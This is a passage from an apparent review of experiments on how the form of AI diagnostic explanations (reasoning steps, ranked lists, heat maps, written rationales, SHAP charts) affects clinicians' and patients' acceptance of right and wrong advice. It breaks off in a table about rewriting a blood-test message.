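Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed its diagnoses as well as its prose. The step-by-step output was right in 16 of 20 cases (80%) and the standard output in 15 (75%). Each case is worth 5 points of a radiologist's score. If 90% of radiologists follow a right diagnosis and none would have found it otherwise, one more right diagnosis adds 4.5 points to their average score. If half would have found it anyway, it adds 2 points. The extra right diagnosis could therefore account for between about a quarter and three-fifths of the 7.2-point difference in radiologists' scores.

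The list was at a bigger disadvantage because its first choice was right for only 13 patients. Its three extra errors could explain most of the 9.7-point gap.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this confound in two ways, with different results. In a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer with step-by-step reasoning were still about 1.7 times those with the standard output and 2.8 times those with the list. However, the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of the form from differences between patients, because GPT-4 failed on different patients depending on the form of explanation.

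The other check kept only the patients for whom the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every form or wrong in every form. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage. Judging from the percentages, this check probably used only eight patients, and the model was probably right about nearly all of them, given how high the scores are. The check therefore suggests that the form matters little when the advice is good, but it can't show which form helps when the advice is bad.

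A third analysis adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts and answers. With this adjustment, the lead of step-by-step explanations over the standard output shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5. Step-by-step explanations differ partly in length and reading time, so the adjustment may also remove some of their real effect.

A cleaner experiment would keep each patient's diagnosis the same and change only how the text presents it. In the meantime, designers can choose how the model reasons separately from what the doctor sees. For example, they can have the model reason in steps to improve its diagnosis and then show the doctor a shorter explanation.

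#### Who followed wrong advice

The researchers also counted how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's. For the list, they used its first entry.

| Model's diagnosis and explanation | Standard output | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
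| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who were shown step-by-step reasoning overrode 69.6% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 20.0% for those shown a list whose explanation was also wrong. This is the paper's best evidence that the form of an explanation affects safety, though each group saw wrong diagnoses for only four to seven patients.

The comparison with the standard output doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' belief that the steps helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was right. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with 189 words of reasoning and 30.6% of the time with 63 words, so the additional reasoning didn't help them catch more errors. They also accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation contained mistakes, which would be surprising if they were checking it closely. The measured benefit over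 the standard output seems to come from better diagnoses and radiologists' greater willingness to accept them.

They argue more persuasively that a list of five conditions can look complete, so a doctor stops thinking of others. In this experiment, the right diagnosis was first or second on the list for 16 patients. It was never among the last three entries, which doctors still had to read.

The wording of the list may also be to blame. One patient had a tumour in a blind eye and growths in her liver, and the right diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. GPT-4's list omitted it. The list labelled metastatic carcinoma, a different type of cancer that has spread, "Best Fit" and gave reasons why each of the other four conditions was less likely, so it amounted to a single argument for the first entry. The high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted fewer wrong answers when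 they saw arguments for and against each answer. Perhaps doctors would also accept fewer wrong answers if the list included the strongest argument against its first entry, but these radiologists did not see such a list.

### Text, a heat map or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, found less favourable results for written explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays, 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. For each image, the software suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

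The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but all the suggestions came from the same image classifier, so accuracy didn't vary with the form of explanation. This avoids the main weakness of the radiologists' experiment. A model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, rather than a general chatbot, generated the text.

Accuracy across all the images did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. With text alone, they agreed with the software on 67.3% of images, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

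Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, so Kayser and colleagues could distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the correctness of the advice. In one example, the software wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly, and participants tended to accept the suggestion. When wrong advice came with a relatively accurate explanation, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. The three true sentences about pneumonia are dangerous for the same reason, since they are accurate statements accompanying wrong advice.

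Conversely, a factually poor explanation could make readers wary of wrong advice, but it could also lead them to reject correct advice. Text was less likely to cause such rejections. When correct advice came with a poor explanation, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map.

The paper recommends combining text and heat maps mainly because, when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, the combination beat no explanation by 6.3 points and text alone by 7.1. But clinicians on a ward don't know which cases those are. The result for wrong advice is a better reason to add the heat map, since it doesn't depend on identifying those cases first. The combination also adds little time. Participants took 43.1 seconds per X-ray with both, 42.8 with text, 39.6 with a heat map and 36.0 with no explanation.

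Participants' preferences would have misled a designer. On average, they ranked written explanations best and heat maps worst, below no explanation at all. They also judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave a report with a box drawn around the suspicious area the best ratings for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across all the forms tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

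### Adding a reason to a bare answer

*AI Transparency Paradox*, a working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of answers with and without a reason. In the study, 257 fourth- to sixth-year students at a medical school in China each worked through 15 cases with advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time.

Students first divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They saw the advice and divided the points again. The researchers paid them more for placing points on the right diagnosis. Some students saw one recommended diagnosis, and others saw probabilities for several. Half of each group also got a reason, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white cell count. The table shows the average share of points on the right diagnosis after the advice.

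| Advice | AI right, no reason | AI right, with reason | AI wrong, no reason | AI wrong, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| Both groups together | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Reasons added 6.3 points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. The paper's abstract instead gives 4.3 and 4.6, and its text gives 6.0 and 4.4. The direction is the same each time, but the exact sizes are unreliable until the researchers reconcile them.

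Using the table's figures, the average benefit at 73% accuracy is 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. Reasons would do more good than harm on average as long as the AI was right more than 44% of the time. This assumes that a point lost does as much harm as a point gained does good. In medicine it may do much more harm, for example if wrong advice leads a doctor to send home a patient with a clot. If it did 3.5 times as much, the average benefit would be gone.

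Wrong advice misled students even when it came without a reason. Among students who began with the right diagnosis and then received wrong advice, the average share on the right diagnosis fell from 79.9% to 35.7% without a reason and to 21.3% with one. Leaving out explanations would have spared these students 14.4 points, but it would not have prevented most of the drop. When the AI was right, students who began with the wrong diagnosis gained 13.8 points from a reason.

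Khanna and colleagues conclude that explaining wrong advice does more harm when the advice gives probabilities than when it gives one diagnosis, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Adding a reason to wrong advice lowered the probability students gave the right diagnosis by 6.6 points when the advice gave probabilities and by 3.1 points when it gave one diagnosis. The 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2. After wrong advice, students who saw explained probabilities still gave the right diagnosis a higher probability (11.6%) than students who saw one unexplained diagnosis (10.4%).

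### Charts with and without clinical language

Attribution charts show the calculation behind a prediction, but clinicians may not know how to read them. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested three forms of advice with 63 surgeons and physicians, who decided how much blood to have ready for patients before an operation. The forms were the software's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with the chart and an interpretation in medical terms. Each participant saw six cases in each form and made a decision before and after seeing the advice.

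The measure of acceptance was "weight of advice", the fraction of the distance a person moves from their initial decision towards a recommendation. A surgeon who plans for two units of blood, reads a recommendation of six and changes her order to five has moved three-quarters of the way and scores 0.75. Among senior staff, the average rose from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.57 with the chart and 0.73 with the added interpretation. For residents, the scores were 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73. In surgical departments, the scores rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be chance.

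Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings also rose. These outcomes don't show whether the orders became more appropriate, because participants might have accepted bad advice just as readily.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular staff. One clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was, but most found the charts intuitive after a short explanation. Some asked for normal ranges beside the patient's values. Another liked a chart because it matched what they would have guessed, which is a weak reason to believe it. Labelling the axes and adding normal ranges are easier improvements than generating a paragraph, and they carry no risk of invented content.

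### Image explanations and biased models

Even before today's chatbots, people hoped that explanations would expose faulty models. In a study published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep the body supplied with oxygen. Some of the AI predictions they saw were deliberately biased. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that biased predictions with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias. The explanations therefore failed as a safeguard, but the figure does not show that they made the harm worse, because it combines their effect with that of the biased predictions.

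Heat maps have also added little to good predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

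These results seem to conflict with Pesapane's small study of breast radiologists, who followed wrong advice about half as often when they had heat maps. The effect may depend on what the picture shows. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations based on features of the particular image than with those based on typical examples. A patch over a specific spot gives a specialist something to inspect. A patch over the shadow on the man's X-ray would be accurate, since the shadow is really there, but useless, since a clot can cause it.

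### Why the experiments disagree

#### Readers and tasks

Practising radiologists read the step-by-step texts, while students and non-specialists read the written explanations that misled people. An experienced reader may know enough to use a good explanation and resist a bad one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a large difference between early-stage and advanced breast imaging residents. The 20 residents in this simulation read written imaging reports with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a line interpreting it. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. Advanced residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for early-stage residents.

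Less expert readers also have the most to gain. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports such a benefit, but its main limit is that all the advice was correct. The same limit applies to *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. Such experiments can show that an explanation helps people accept good advice, but they can't show that the explanation is safe. More recent research on skin images also included primary care physicians, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations may sometimes do more harm than good.

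Expertise does not fully explain how often clinicians follow a model's wrong diagnoses. Radiologists followed 80% of the wrong first entries in GPT-4's lists of diagnoses, while equally qualified radiologists followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses in its step-by-step texts.

The tasks also differed. The radiologists had to type a diagnosis, the X-ray readers judged one suggested finding, and the students chose among five conditions. Someone judging a single suggested finding can reject it by saying it is absent, but someone who has to name the disease needs an alternative diagnosis, which is harder to find in an unfamiliar case. Explanations have the most room to help or harm in moderately difficult cases, because doctors don't need advice on easy cases and may have no basis for judging the explanation in very hard ones. In the radiologists' experiment, the pattern was similar for the easier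 and harder halves of the cases, but the researchers had left out cases they considered too easy or too difficult.

#### Facts that distinguish one diagnosis from another

Explanations often state facts that a reader can check, but accurate facts don't guarantee correct advice. In the X-ray experiment, accurate statements made wrong advice more convincing. A true finding, such as the man's fever, may fit several diagnoses.

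A more useful explanation would state something that should differ between the likely diagnoses. For the man with chest pain, that might be "A clot is less likely if both calves are normal. The notes record a swollen calf." To check this, the doctor would have to look at the one finding that counts against pneumonia. None of these experiments tested this kind of explanation separately, so its usefulness remains a hypothesis, but it would be simple to add to the next experiment. Links to sources make individual claims easier to check, but they don't make those claims better at distinguishing one disease from another.

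#### How often the advice is wrong

The AI's advice was wrong in 20% to 35% of cases in the radiologists' experiment, 30% in the X-ray experiment and 27% in the students' experiment. These error rates give researchers enough errors to study. But participants also see the AI fail regularly, which would happen less often with a more accurate tool.

Clinicians' reliance on a tool can change as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lung. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the positive flags, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard, and the falling rejection rate alone can't distinguish between the two. Either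 way, an hour-long experiment may not predict how a form of explanation performs after two years.

#### Old models in recent experiments

The radiologists in Spitzer's study took part in late 2025, but the advice they received came from a version of GPT-4 dated February 2024. The medical students used GPT-4o, and the X-ray explanations came from a small specialised model. The breast imaging simulation appeared in October 2026 with cases written by GPT-4 Turbo. Current models will probably make fewer mistakes than these, so the benefit of following correct advice should grow. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, because the obvious ones will be gone.

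Newer clinical trials tend to compare care with and without a language model instead of comparing forms of explanation. *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, published in 2026, is a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical system from Google. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses and usually noticed them, and assessments made with its help contained fewer errors overall. These results are encouraging for supervised use, but a designer can't use them to choose between showing the cardiologist a list, a paragraph or a chain of reasoning. Truss and colleagues used a 2026 model to explain charts, but measured only how well people felt they understood.

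None of the experiments that compared forms of explanation by diagnostic accuracy used a model released in 2026. Their rankings are therefore a reason to test the forms with such a model, but they can't replace that test.

### Matching the form to the decision

Sometimes an answer alone is enough. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which software analysed their heart tracings. For patients in the intervention group, doctors received a report and a warning when the software predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or roughly one fewer death for every 143 patients. The software was not a language model, and the trial did not test whether a longer explanation would have done better. But the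 warning was meant to make doctors look at the patient again, which they could do safely even if the prediction was wrong.

A diagnosis needs more explanation, because acting on a wrong one can delay the right treatment. For the emergency doctor, a reasonable first version would give a short rationale, the strongest recorded finding against the diagnosis, and a mark on the X-ray if the software used the image. She could open the full reasoning on request. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the 189-word long form would take 47 seconds of her minute, and the 63-word short form would take 16. Intensive-care staff also asked for short, optional explanations.

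A ranked list of diagnoses is harder to recommend for a doctor under pressure. It might still suit a specialist with half an hour, if it includes the case against the first diagnosis and a clear warning that the right one may not be on the list.

The maker should then compare its chosen form with the bare answer, using the same advice in both cases and including some advice that is wrong. It should also test whether readers respond to the explanation's content or only to the presence of text. One method comes from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, where researchers created faulty explanations by shuffling the scores among the patient's features. They left the recommended insulin dose unchanged and did not warn the doctors. If doctors are just as willing to accept a dose with a scrambled explanation, the explanation isn't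 helping them check it.

| Form | Benefit | Failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Quick to read, and enough when the response is a safe one, such as examining the patient | Gives the doctor nothing to check, and a wrong answer still persuades | Strong for one heart-tracing warning that reduced deaths, weak for diagnoses from language models |
| Short rationale | Helped students use right advice | Made wrong advice more persuasive | Moderate: a randomised experiment by Khanna and colleagues, with inconsistent effect sizes |
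| Ranked differential diagnosis | Names alternatives | Radiologists followed 63% to 80% of wrong first entries | Moderate: a randomised experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which the model's first choice was also less accurate |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Largest gain in radiologists' accuracy, 12.2 points over no AI | Takes longer to read, and exposed no more errors than a shorter text | Moderate for the gain over no AI, weak for the gain over shorter text because the model's accuracy differed |
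| Heat map | Readers resisted wrong advice better than with text alone | Added little for neurosurgeons, and image explanations did not expose biased predictions | Mixed results, many from small studies |
| Text with image | 7.3 points more accurate than text alone when advice was wrong | No significant gain over all cases | Moderate: a controlled experiment by Kayser and colleagues, with an older model and no specialist radiologists |
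| Attribution chart with clinical interpretation | Clinicians accepted and liked it more than a chart alone | May increase acceptance of bad advice too | Moderate for acceptance, none for better decisions |

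## Explaining to patients and other lay readers

Most patients lack the medical knowledge that clinicians can use to check an explanation, yet many read a chatbot's advice before they see a doctor. DHInsights cites a recent poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, in which one in three people used AI chatbots for advice about their physical or mental health.

Two experiments on skin disease provide the most detailed evidence on how written explanations affect lay readers. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, and the main figures that DHInsights quotes from that version match the preprint.

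### Lay people judging photographs of moles

Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Before this, they had a short lesson on the warning signs, such as an uneven border, and answered some practice questions. An image classifier also labeled every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that ten of its labels were correct and two were wrong.

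Participants saw the verdict in one of four forms, assigned at random. Some saw only the verdict and a confidence score. Others also saw a heat map, three similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's verdict, right or wrong, and asked it to explain why the photograph showed that condition. GPT-4V was therefore justifying another model's answer and could not report how the classifier had reached it.

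The table shows how many percentage points each form added to participants' accuracy or took away from it.

| What came with the photograph | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Verdict and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Verdict and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Verdict and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

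The forms of explanation that helped most when the classifier was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would be expected if explanations made people follow the classifier more often without helping them judge it. Average accuracy still rose, from 69.7% to 75.8%, because the classifier was right five times out of six.

The four forms did not differ significantly in their effect over all photographs, so the text's lead of 7.7 points to 4.8 could be due to chance. The extra harm from text when the classifier was wrong was statistically significant, but only narrowly. In the researchers' adjusted analysis, text did 4.8 points more harm than the verdict alone, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

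Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so the overall gain of 6.1 points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point. Fewer false alarms save people worry and needless appointments, but missing a melanoma is more serious because it can be fatal.

#### Why the wrong explanations were convincing

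One photograph showed an irregular but harmless mole that the classifier had labelled a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation mentioned that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a real warning sign. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely invented features but often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, participants did 11.7 points better with text than with a heat map, and 9.2 points better than with similar photographs. They seem to have responded more to the presence of text than to its quality, although the dermatologists agreed only moderately about which explanations were good. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations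 more convincing when they were vague or generic.

Text explanations also made participants' confidence a less reliable sign of their accuracy when the classifier was wrong. A patient who is confident in a wrong answer has little reason to seek a second opinion.

The experiment was simpler than real life. A person worried about a mole knows whether it has grown or bled, which a stranger's photograph does not show, and must decide more than whether it is a melanoma. The researchers also acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone more confident. The experiment took place in spring 2024, and a current model might write more careful or more persuasive explanations.

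### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

The physicians had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, and the software could suggest any of 34 common skin diseases. On average, the software was wrong on 2.5 of the 12.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and the right diagnosis was among their three choices 16.1% of the time. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. First-choice accuracy rose by 25.8 points when the software gave only a diagnosis and by 17.7 points when it also gave a written explanation. The 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better, so it is too early to conclude that physicians do best without explanations.

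Wrong suggestions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever form the explanation took. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the errors, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall. The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion.

The main problem is that the physicians' accuracy without help, 11.5%, was too low to fall much. Together they saw about 380 wrong suggestions, or about 95 with each form of explanation, and they would have got about 11 of those 95 photographs right without help. The finding that text did them no harm therefore depends on what happened to about 11 correct answers, or perhaps fewer if the photographs that misled the software were also hard for people.

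Accuracy also misses some cases in which advice misleads people. Suppose the right diagnosis is pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash. A doctor first writes "eczema", then changes her answer to Lyme disease because the software wrongly suggests it. She has followed bad advice, but both answers score zero. The lay experiment avoided this problem because it had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the classifier's wrong verdict gave up a correct one. To test how well physicians resist bad advice, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the software's wrong diagnosis.

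The physicians may also have been cautious about all the suggestions. The software was right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' first choice was right only about 33% of the time with its help. They therefore put at most about four in ten of the correct suggestions first. In about another quarter of cases, the right diagnosis was their second or third choice. Someone who gives little weight to any suggestion will resist the wrong ones but miss much of the benefit of the right ones.

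The best evidence that experience helps is that 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the software more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Differences in difficulty cannot explain this.

Text did have one apparent advantage for physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy much better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This could matter even if their diagnoses are no better, because a doctor who knows when she is probably wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

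### Who counted as deferential

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who gave a right answer only when the AI was right. The definition is meant to identify people who always go along with the AI, but it also includes people who would have made the same mistakes without it.

A lay participant who ignored the classifier and had a 69.7% chance of judging any photograph correctly would have about a 9% chance (0.303²) of misjudging both of the photographs the classifier got wrong. For a physician who was right 11.5% of the time, that chance would be about 78% (0.885²). A physician who never looked at the classifier's suggestions would therefore probably count as deferential.

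This weakens two of the study's conclusions. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0), but some of that gap may reflect skill instead of deference. Deferential lay people were also less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%), and the researchers infer that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That may be true, but weaker participants were more likely to miss both photographs anyway, so the definition alone would produce part of the difference.

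The results on the order of presentation use the same measure. In half of the conditions, participants decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion. In the others, they saw the suggestion with the photograph, made a decision, and then reconsidered it with the suggestion hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by only 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for physicians, and neither difference was significant.

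More participants were deferential when the AI came first. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, in those given written explanations. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of form and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 points is a difference of three or four people. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance. This difference is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is too little evidence that presentation order changes how physicians respond to written explanations.

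### Why fluent text persuades people who cannot check it

A written argument can change what people believe without giving them new evidence. In the common-sense experiment by Palta and colleagues, one question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the suggested answer was a bedroom. The argument for this answer was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the argument against it was that people in many households share a bedroom. Neither argument contained information about the person in the question.

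The researchers asked people to rate answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). These are the average ratings for questions about social situations. The gap is calculated from the other two columns.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| An argument for it | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| An argument against it | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
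| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Every kind of text narrowed the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers. On a second set of questions, about general knowledge of everyday life, the gap fell from 1.94 to between 1.05 and 1.46. The ratings without text came from an earlier study with different raters, so differences between the two groups of raters may explain some of the change.

People rated right answers lower when they were given arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people do not expect anyone to argue for something obvious, so the argument makes them doubt it. Arguments against an answer had a stronger effect than arguments for it. An argument's length made little difference, so a designer cannot assume that a short explanation will be less persuasive than a long one.

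These results are also a reason not to simply show patients both sides, although that format worked best against wrong answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment. In the common-sense experiment, people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones with both arguments than with none, even though the questions were about ordinary life. A patient reading the arguments for and against melanoma has less knowledge to judge them with.

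In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) suggest why people defer to such text. Their paper is a conceptual argument, not an experiment, and mainly concerns the reasoning that chatbots display. They argue that text that resembles human reasoning makes software seem able to think. That alone would not make people rely on it, since they do not take medical advice from everyone who can think. Readers defer when they also believe that the software knows more than they do.

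People learn from experience how much to trust most machines. The paper's example is a washing machine that underestimates how long a cycle will take, which its owner soon notices. A patient rarely gets such feedback. If an app tells her that a mole is harmless, months may pass before she finds out whether it was right. Links to sources may not help much. Lack and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw a Google AI summary clicked a link to check it.

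Xu and colleagues also think that people accept text more easily because it takes less effort. Readers have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs, but a paragraph gives them both the conclusion and the reasons. After reading about an irregular border, they may see one on an ambiguous mole. Zewe quotes the lead researcher, Orson Xu, as saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and test the explanation against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. These accounts are plausible, but the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

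Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage models from giving users reasons for their outputs. This goes further than the evidence supports. In the mole experiment, lay people lost 14.6 points when they saw a wrong verdict alone and 21.1 points when text accompanied it. Removing the text would have prevented less than a third of the harm. It would also have removed information that a patient may need to act or object. A better rule is to leave out the argument for a diagnosis and keep whatever helps the patient decide what to do next.

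### Where conversations with a chatbot go wrong

People who consult a chatbot have to describe their problem before they get an explanation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied the whole exchange in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants imagined being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

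Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
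|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Person with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Person with their usual sources | More often than people with a model (1.76 times the odds) | About as often as people with a model |

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people who used them did worse at identifying conditions than people who searched the web. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. This drop of roughly 26 points arose partly because people left out important details and partly because the models misinterpreted what they wrote. A larger drop, of 34 points or more, came between the conversation and the participant's final answer, after a relevant condition had already appeared on the screen.

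The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers. One model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Another conversation included the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in Britain.

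In the most dangerous example, two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could tell from the reply that a small change in wording would have produced the opposite advice.

This finding is compatible with the mole experiment, in which lay people followed the AI too readily. They tended to accept the mole classifier's single verdict, while people using the chatbots tended to miss the right answer among several suggestions. Neither group had a good way to tell which advice was right.

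Better conversations would not be enough. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the wrong level of care more than four times in ten. Participants in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Designers therefore can't rely on the model to choose the right action and work only on expressing it clearly.

The experiment took place in autumn 2024. Current models know more medicine and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether the people using them will also do better. The participants were also not ill, and someone in real pain might describe symptoms more fully or think less clearly.

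### What a readability score leaves out

Language models are good at writing readable text. *Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management*, a systematic review, found that studies rated the readability of the models' answers highly, from 67% to 98%. Some studies found the answers easier to understand than web pages or material written by people. Advice on conditions such as diabetes and obesity suited readers with at least a high-school education, but it is unclear how well it works for people with less. The review also found missing or contradictory answers and references to nonexistent sources.

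A common measure of readability is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the number of years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Consider an invented patient, a 67-year-old man who takes ramipril for high blood pressure. A routine blood test puts his potassium at 5.8 millimoles per litre, above the usual upper limit of about 5.3. High potassium can disturb the rhythm of the heart. The surgery's software sends him this comment:

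"Your potassium is a little high. This is common and often harmless. It can happen when blood cells break in the tube on the way to the lab. Some blood pressure tablets can also raise it a little."

The comment has 38 words in four sentences and 50 syllables, so its reading grade is about 3.6, and an eight- or nine-year-old could read it. Each sentence is broadly true, but the man still doesn't know whether to do anything, and he may well decide that his tablets are the harmless cause. The grade would have been the same if the first sentence had wrongly called his potassium "low".

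Plain wording can also hide a mistake already in the source. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports on a January 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health that tested 20 language models with false medical claims. The models accepted about 9% of the claims when the wording was casual and 46% when it was clinical. One false claim, written in the style of a hospital discharge note, was that patients with bleeding in the gullet should drink cold milk every day.

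When a patient asks a chatbot to simplify a hospital letter that contains an error, the chatbot may repeat the error in friendlier words. Chatbot makers should therefore test their products on letters with planted errors. They should also check the chatbot's version against the patient's record and the relevant guideline, because a version that matches the letter perfectly would still contain the error.

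### Rewriting the message around an action

A better comment on the blood test would start with what the patient should do. A doctor would have to approve its details, including the time limits.

| Part of the message | What the patient reads | Problem it deals with |
|---|---|---|
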